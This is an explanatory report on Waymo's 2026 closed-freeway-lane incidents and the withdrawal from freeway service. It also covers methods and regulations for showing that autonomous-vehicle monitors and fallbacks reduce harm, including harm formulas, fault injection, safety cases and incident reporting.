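The published counts do not show whether the June remedy worked. The reports list 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet had grown between these periods, and the spring period included a restriction on freeway driving, so the rate per kilometre may have risen or fallen. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate it without the distance driven on freeways. Published accounts of the November filing mention no entries between late June and October. If there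 were none, the remedy may have worked until something changed, such as the software, the kind of roadworks or the arrival of Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not cover.

The filings don't show how many cars misperceived the closure and how many planned badly. Waymo left the cause field blank in both versions of the June report, and its description of the defect uses "and/or". The two faults need different repairs, so a company that fixes only the planner may leave the larger fault in place. If it fixes perception and then sees fewer cars entering closures, the drop may be due to chance.

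Finding out whether a fix has worked also takes time. Suppose cars enter closed lanes on one day in ten, and the days are independent. An update that changes nothing still has a 73% chance of being followed by three days without an entry. That chance doesn't fall below 5% until the run reaches 29 days. But an operator can't gather this evidence while its fleet is off the freeways. Waymo says it is continuing to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). That seems right, provided Waymo seeks out closures, because ordinary freeway driving involves few of them. Even then, Waymo would need about 300 different closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its cars misread fewer than one in 100.

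### Waymo's reply

Waymo points out that the US 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and the recalls standard steps in refining its technology. After the spring entries, it had told Quartz (2026) that it restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified the regulators itself. It also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers.

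According to Rivers, Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 autumn entries, which is good news but weak evidence of safety. If the entries were independent, that record would be compatible with a collision chance of up to 24% per entry. Several happened on the same day, so they probably weren't independent and the true limit is probably higher. "Isolated" also seems inaccurate for mistakes that came in groups of three, five and seven, made by cars that run the same software.

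The comparison with human drivers is more relevant, but it covers all of Waymo's driverless miles. The cars can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious weakness in one kind of place, especially one they seldom visit.

### What withdrawal costs

Waymo passengers can no longer travel by freeway in the five of its 15 metropolitan areas that offered the service. Some will accept a longer trip. Travelling 20 kilometres takes 12 minutes at an average of 100 km/h, but 34 minutes at an average of 35 km/h on city streets. Hogan notes that the whole fleet is back to driving mainly on local roads and minor highways. Those roads have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, so avoiding roadworks can expose passengers to other dangers.

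Other passengers will drive themselves or take a taxi with a human driver. If Waymo's cars really are safer, this causes some injuries that the cars would have avoided. Let *n* be the number of entries that withdrawal prevents each week, *c* the chance that an entry injures somebody, and *j* the number of extra injury crashes each week on the trips that people now make in other ways. Withdrawal then reduces injury crashes if

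n × c > j

Suppose Waymo's fleet made 50,000 freeway trips a week of 20 kilometres each, and withdrawal moves half of them to human drivers, who have one injury crash every two million kilometres. Those drivers would have 0.25 injury crashes a week. If the 82% reduction also holds on freeways, Waymo's cars would have had 0.045 on the same trips, so the difference, *j*, is about 0.2. The autumn entries came at about 1.9 a week, so withdrawal is worthwhile if an entry has more than about an 11% chance of injuring somebody. The trips that stay with Waymo but move to city streets would probably raise that threshold.

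Apart from the entry rate and Waymo's 82%, these numbers are invented, but they show that the decision isn't obvious. Eleven entries without a collision are too few to tell whether the chance is as high as 11%. The formula also counts every injury crash as equal, though a car driving at speed into a group of workers could kill several people. That makes withdrawal the better choice, at least until Waymo can explain why its earlier fixes failed.

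A narrower restriction might keep more of the benefit. If 80% of lane closures but only 20% of freeway trips were at night, a night-time ban would prevent most of the entries while stopping only a fifth of the trips. This would have been reasonable to try in April, but by November several remedies had failed, and the DMV had less reason to trust another partial one.

Withdrawing cars from a type of road also creates a new problem. Hogan asks what happens if a police detour leads a robotaxi onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. The car would have to disobey the police, break its own restriction, or stop in the road and ask for help. An operator that imposes such a ban should decide beforehand what its cars should do if they end up on a banned road.

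## How can one show that these measures reduce harm?

Waymo changed its cars' software and operations several times in 2026 to keep them out of closed freeway lanes, but the published counts still don't show whether the June remedy worked. To judge such a change, an operator needs to know how much harm its cars cause with the change and how much they would have caused without it. Nobody can observe both on the same drive, so engineers have to estimate the difference.

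### What is left after a measure has acted

Burton would judge an operation-time measure by the share of the model's remaining potentially hazardous errors that it mitigates. If the model makes ten such errors per million kilometres and the measure mitigates nine, the measure is 90% effective. Engineers calculate this share separately for each class of error, such as missed pedestrians, and compare it with the share that the safety argument requires for that class.

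However, Burton's accompanying formula counts the errors that the measure *detects*, which doesn't match this definition. A car can detect that its camera has missed someone and still hit that person at a lower speed. The share also ignores false activations, so a car could score 100% even if it braked for every shadow.

Both problems go away if one adds up the harm instead. Let *N* be the number of dangerous errors per million kilometres and *h* the average harm of each if nothing intervenes. Let *c* be the share detected, *r* the fraction of the harm that remains after the car has responded, *F* the number of false activations and *f* the harm of each. The total is then

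H = N(1 − c)h + Ncrh + Ff

The first term covers undetected errors, the second detected errors with reduced severity, and the third needless responses. Suppose there are ten dangerous errors with a harm of 1 each, so that the total without any measure is 10. A response leaves 0.2 of the harm, and a false activation does a harm of 0.01. (All these values are invented.)

| Errors detected | False activations | Harm from undetected errors | Harm from detected errors | Harm from false activations | Total |
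|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 60% | 100 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 12.8 |

The measure in the last row detects as many errors as the one in the first row, but it does more harm than having no measure. At 90% detection, the break-even point is 720 false activations per million kilometres. At that point, 9 of every 729 activations (1.2%) are justified, which matches the threshold calculated for a single decision from the same harm values.

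The formula can also help a team decide what to work on. With the values in the first row, raising detection from 90% to 95% lowers the total to 3.4, while halving the harm that remains after a response lowers it to 2.9. Here the team would reduce harm more by improving the brakes than by improving the monitor.

Averages can still mislead. Suppose nine of the ten errors cause harm of 0.2 each and the tenth causes 8.2, again totalling 10. A measure that catches the nine small errors and misses the large one is 90% effective by count, but with 100 false activations the total harm only falls to 9.56. This is a good reason to follow Burton and treat each class of error separately.

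### Putting errors in on purpose

In fault injection, engineers insert an error into a running system and observe how the rest of it responds. They might delete a pedestrian from the list of detected objects, shift a car's detected position sideways by a metre, delay the images or smear simulated mud on the lens. Bansal and colleagues, for example, deleted a stationary vehicle from a neural network's output to see whether their safety layer would brake.

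In simulation, engineers can run the same scene twice, once with the measure on and once with it off, which they can't do on the road. Comparing the two runs lets them estimate *c* and *r*, but not *N*, because they chose how many errors to insert.

The estimates are also reliable only if the inserted errors resemble real ones. If engineers delete a pedestrian from one frame in ten, in daylight, almost any check over time will detect the error. Real models tend to miss the same person in every frame, at dusk or behind a parked van, and the monitor may be weak in the same conditions. Engineers should therefore insert errors that the model has actually made, with their original duration and weather.

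This is harder with newer end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision. Such a system may have no list of objects from which to delete a pedestrian, so engineers have to alter the camera images instead and can't be sure how this affects the model's perception. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan notes that these systems' results may be hard to reproduce and that causes may be hard to trace after an accident.

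Simulated tests also need large samples. Zhong and colleagues tested their robot planner in 600 simulated episodes. It succeeded 7 percentage points more often than a version with the fixed safety check alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It also beat another version by 3 points, but they reported that this difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They chose their metrics and comparisons in advance, so they couldn't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. Developers of vehicle fallbacks could easily do the same.

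### Tracks, recordings and public roads

Track tests involve real brakes, tyres and delays. In a simulation, engineers have to assume that the brakes take, say, half a second to act, but they can measure the delay in a track test with a soft dummy. Track tests are therefore a good way to estimate *r*, but they are slow, and the engineers know in advance what will step out in front of the car. If the car stops in time in all 20 tests of a scenario, its true failure rate in that scenario could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

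Replaying recorded drives is comparatively cheap. Engineers feed old sensor data to new software and count how often it would have acted. At a rate of 100 false activations per million kilometres, 100,000 kilometres of recordings should contain about ten, enough for a rough estimate of *F*. Replay provides little information about *f*, because the driver behind was following a car that never braked and can't react to the new software's braking. Replay can also reveal some missed objects, since a person the model missed at 60 metres may be obvious in the images taken at 10 metres. If the model missed the person in every image, the error stays hidden unless somebody labels the images by hand.

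Only field data include the reactions of real traffic when a car stops. But comparing the months before and after an update mixes its effect with changes in season, routes and fleet size. A fairer method is to install the update first in a randomly chosen half of the cars and compare the two halves. Companies often release software in stages anyway, to catch bugs before they reach every car.

Even when half of a fleet runs the old software and half runs the new, it can take millions of kilometres to show a difference. Suppose the old software has ten collisions per million kilometres and the new one four. After each half has driven a million kilometres, the expected result is ten collisions against four, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if the update had made no difference. After three million kilometres each, the expected result is 30 against 12, which would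 be hard to attribute to chance.

Field data can overstate how many dangerous errors a monitor catches, because the operator learns of an error mainly when the monitor catches it or when it leads to a collision or a complaint. Suppose a monitor catches six out of ten errors, and only one of the other four leads to a collision or a complaint. The operator knows of seven errors, six of them caught, and calculates a detection rate of 86% when the true rate is 60%. To avoid this, the operator would have to search a random sample of ordinary driving for errors that nobody noticed.

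### Rare errors and failures that come together

Dangerous errors are rare, so there are few to learn from. In the example, a fleet meets ten per million kilometres. If its monitor catches nine of the ten, the true detection rate could be anything from about 55% to over 99%. That range is too wide to show whether the first or second row of the table applies. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 errors, or 14 million kilometres, and the software will probably have changed by then.

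Deaths are so rare that, by Kalra and Paddock's 2016 calculation, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than American drivers.

Measuring each part separately and multiplying the results makes the system look safer than it is if the parts tend to fail together, as with the paired sensors described earlier.

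Ferreira and Fallahi are careful about this. To rate a combination of sensors, they use

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)

where each *q* is one sensor's contribution between 0 and 1. Three sensors rated 0.8 together score 0.992. The expression is identical to the chance that at least one of three independent sensors works, and a reader could easily take the result for a 99.2% success rate. Ferreira and Fallahi state that it is only an engineering rule for diminishing returns, and that causes which affect several sensors at once need a model of their own.

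Multiplying the success rates of successive steps can also go wrong if engineers average each rate over the wrong conditions. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of errors in dry weather and 50% in rain, and the response prevents harm in 95% of the detected cases in dry weather and 50% in rain. If 80% of the driving is dry, both rates average 86%, and their product is 74%. But if 80% of the dangerous errors happen in rain, the measure prevents harm in only 38% of cases. Engineers have to test the whole chain together, in the conditions in which the model tends to fail.

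### How a safety case uses the evidence

No single method is sufficient, so developers combine the evidence in an argument called a safety case. Test results support narrow claims, for instance that the monitor detects at least 90% of missed pedestrians within 30 metres, and these claims together support a claim about the whole vehicle.

Burton's effectiveness measure fits into this structure. For each kind of error, the developer needs one piece of evidence that the model performs well enough and another that the operation-time measures catch the required share of the remaining errors. From all this evidence, the developer infers that the system's failure rate is acceptable. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make it as small as possible. If the leap is still too large, the developer has to improve the model or reduce the demands on it, for example by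 narrowing the conditions in which the car drives.

ISO/PAS 8800, the AI supplement to the car industry's safety standards, has a chapter on arguing that an AI component is safe and another on measures during operation. It doesn't set a minimum detection rate for all monitors. The required rate depends on the rest of the vehicle, since a car that never exceeds 30 km/h can tolerate more missed objects than one on a motorway.

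UL 4600, written mainly by Koopman and first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It sets no pass marks for driving, but it has long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the safety case has to address, and it calls for an independent assessment. It also uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. Using them is better than waiting for crashes because a company can find out that a claim is false before anyone is hurt. For example, if the safety case claims 90% detection and data from the road give 60%, the claim is false and the company has to deal with it.

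The UN rules of June 2026 take a similar approach. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the UN vehicle forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. According to UN News, the safety management system must undergo audits and cover the driving system's whole life, and test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria.

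It remains unclear how much testing of the fallback is enough. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance under which "sufficient" refers to the scope of the tests on the fallback response. In it, the Commission encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and how many they ran, but it removed an earlier reference to statistical methods for setting the sample size. Scenarios differ too much between a parking system and a robotaxi for one number to fit both, but a manufacturer could still state what failure rate its tests rule out. Otherwise, people may take 20 successful stops as proof that the fallback is reliable.

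California has required a structured safety case since April 2026. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies must describe how their evidence supports the case but need not submit all of it, because it may be long and highly technical. The department can ask for more about particular incidents. This is practical, but it means outsiders mostly have to take a figure like 90% on trust.

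### What companies have to report

A safety case written before launch contains assumptions that only reports from the road can correct. The UN reporting duty covers vehicles that fail to reach a mitigated risk condition but not those that reach one in an unsafe place, a gap that SAE described. According to SAE, the duty also leaves out conflicts that occur while a vehicle is reaching that condition, such as a lorry having to swerve around a braking car.

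The omission could hide most of the problem. If 1,000 vehicles attempted the manoeuvre, ten failed and another 100 stopped in a live traffic lane, the reported failure rate would be 1%, although 11% of the attempts ended badly. In terms of the harm formula, the regulator would see little of the harm that remains after a response and almost none of the harm that false activations cause.

The list of reportable driving-system failures that UNECE discussed in August 2026 includes hardware failures and reduced computing power. It is less clear whether the list would include a model that works as built but misreads a row of cones.

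Governments know about some of these gaps. Among the October papers on GlobalAutoRegs, a British one calls the definition of a "critical occurrence" logically inconsistent, and European Commission papers propose measurable reporting criteria and indicators that give warning before anyone is hurt. The Commission tested such indicators on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a ranking score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing. However, the recordings show people driving their own cars. An automated car could keep a safe distance from everything it detects, and so look safe on this indicator, until it hits something it failed to detect. Final drafts of any changes may come as late as January 2029.

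California's reports are more detailed. The state used to collect "disengagements", meaning every time a test car left autonomous mode, but stopped because they included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Companies now report only takeovers in which a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. This excludes many uninformative takeovers, but perhaps also some of the most useful ones. For example, if a test driver brakes because the car is heading for a pedestrian it hasn't detected, the company has to decide whether the system malfunctioned.

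The form for these reports, California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025), has nine categories of cause, including software, hardware, weather and construction, but none specific to machine learning. A programming bug and a gap in the training data would both appear only as a "software issue" unless the company explains the difference in its description. The form covers only Level 3 cars and test cars with a driver.

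Driverless fleets instead report "immobilizations" every quarter (California DMV, 2026). The *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (California DMV, 2025) has fields for the place, the speed limit, how long the car was stopped and what staff did to move it. The company also states whether the car blocked emergency vehicles, stopped on rail tracks or was one of several stuck together. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, supported these additions, which would capture much of what the UN reports miss. However, the definition of an immobilization depends on manual intervention, such as somebody driving the car away, so a car that blocks a lane for five minutes and then leaves on a remote assistant's advice may not appear.

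### Why crash rates are not enough

Zhong and colleagues argue that anyone who reports a robot's collision rate should also report how often it uses its fallback, because a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops isn't useful. They count each fallback step separately, from a safe stop through backing up and replanning to calling a human.

The argument is stronger for road vehicles, because each stop also burdens other people. Two fleets could each have one injury crash per million kilometres, while one stops in a live lane five times over that distance and the other 500 times. The second fleet would delay far more ambulances despite having the same crash rate.

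A low fallback rate isn't good in itself, since a monitor that never raises an alarm produces no fallbacks. The rate is informative when read together with the crash rate. If an update halves the number of fallback stops and the crash rate stays level, the old software was probably stopping needlessly. If the crash rate rises, the monitor has probably become less sensitive. To tell these cases apart early, the operator could review a sample of stops and publish how many had a good reason.

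The public currently gets mostly crash figures. In the United States, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, and applied in 2026 to extend that requirement. Crash figures leave out stops that block the road without hurting anyone, even long ones. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. Those rates cover the whole car, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from a monitor, a brake or a remote assistant. When a senator asked seven companies how often their remote staff help, all declined to say.

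California may be the first place to close part of this gap. Its DMV now collects miles travelled, hard-braking events and immobilisations, so it could publish each company's rate of immobilisations per million miles without asking for new data.
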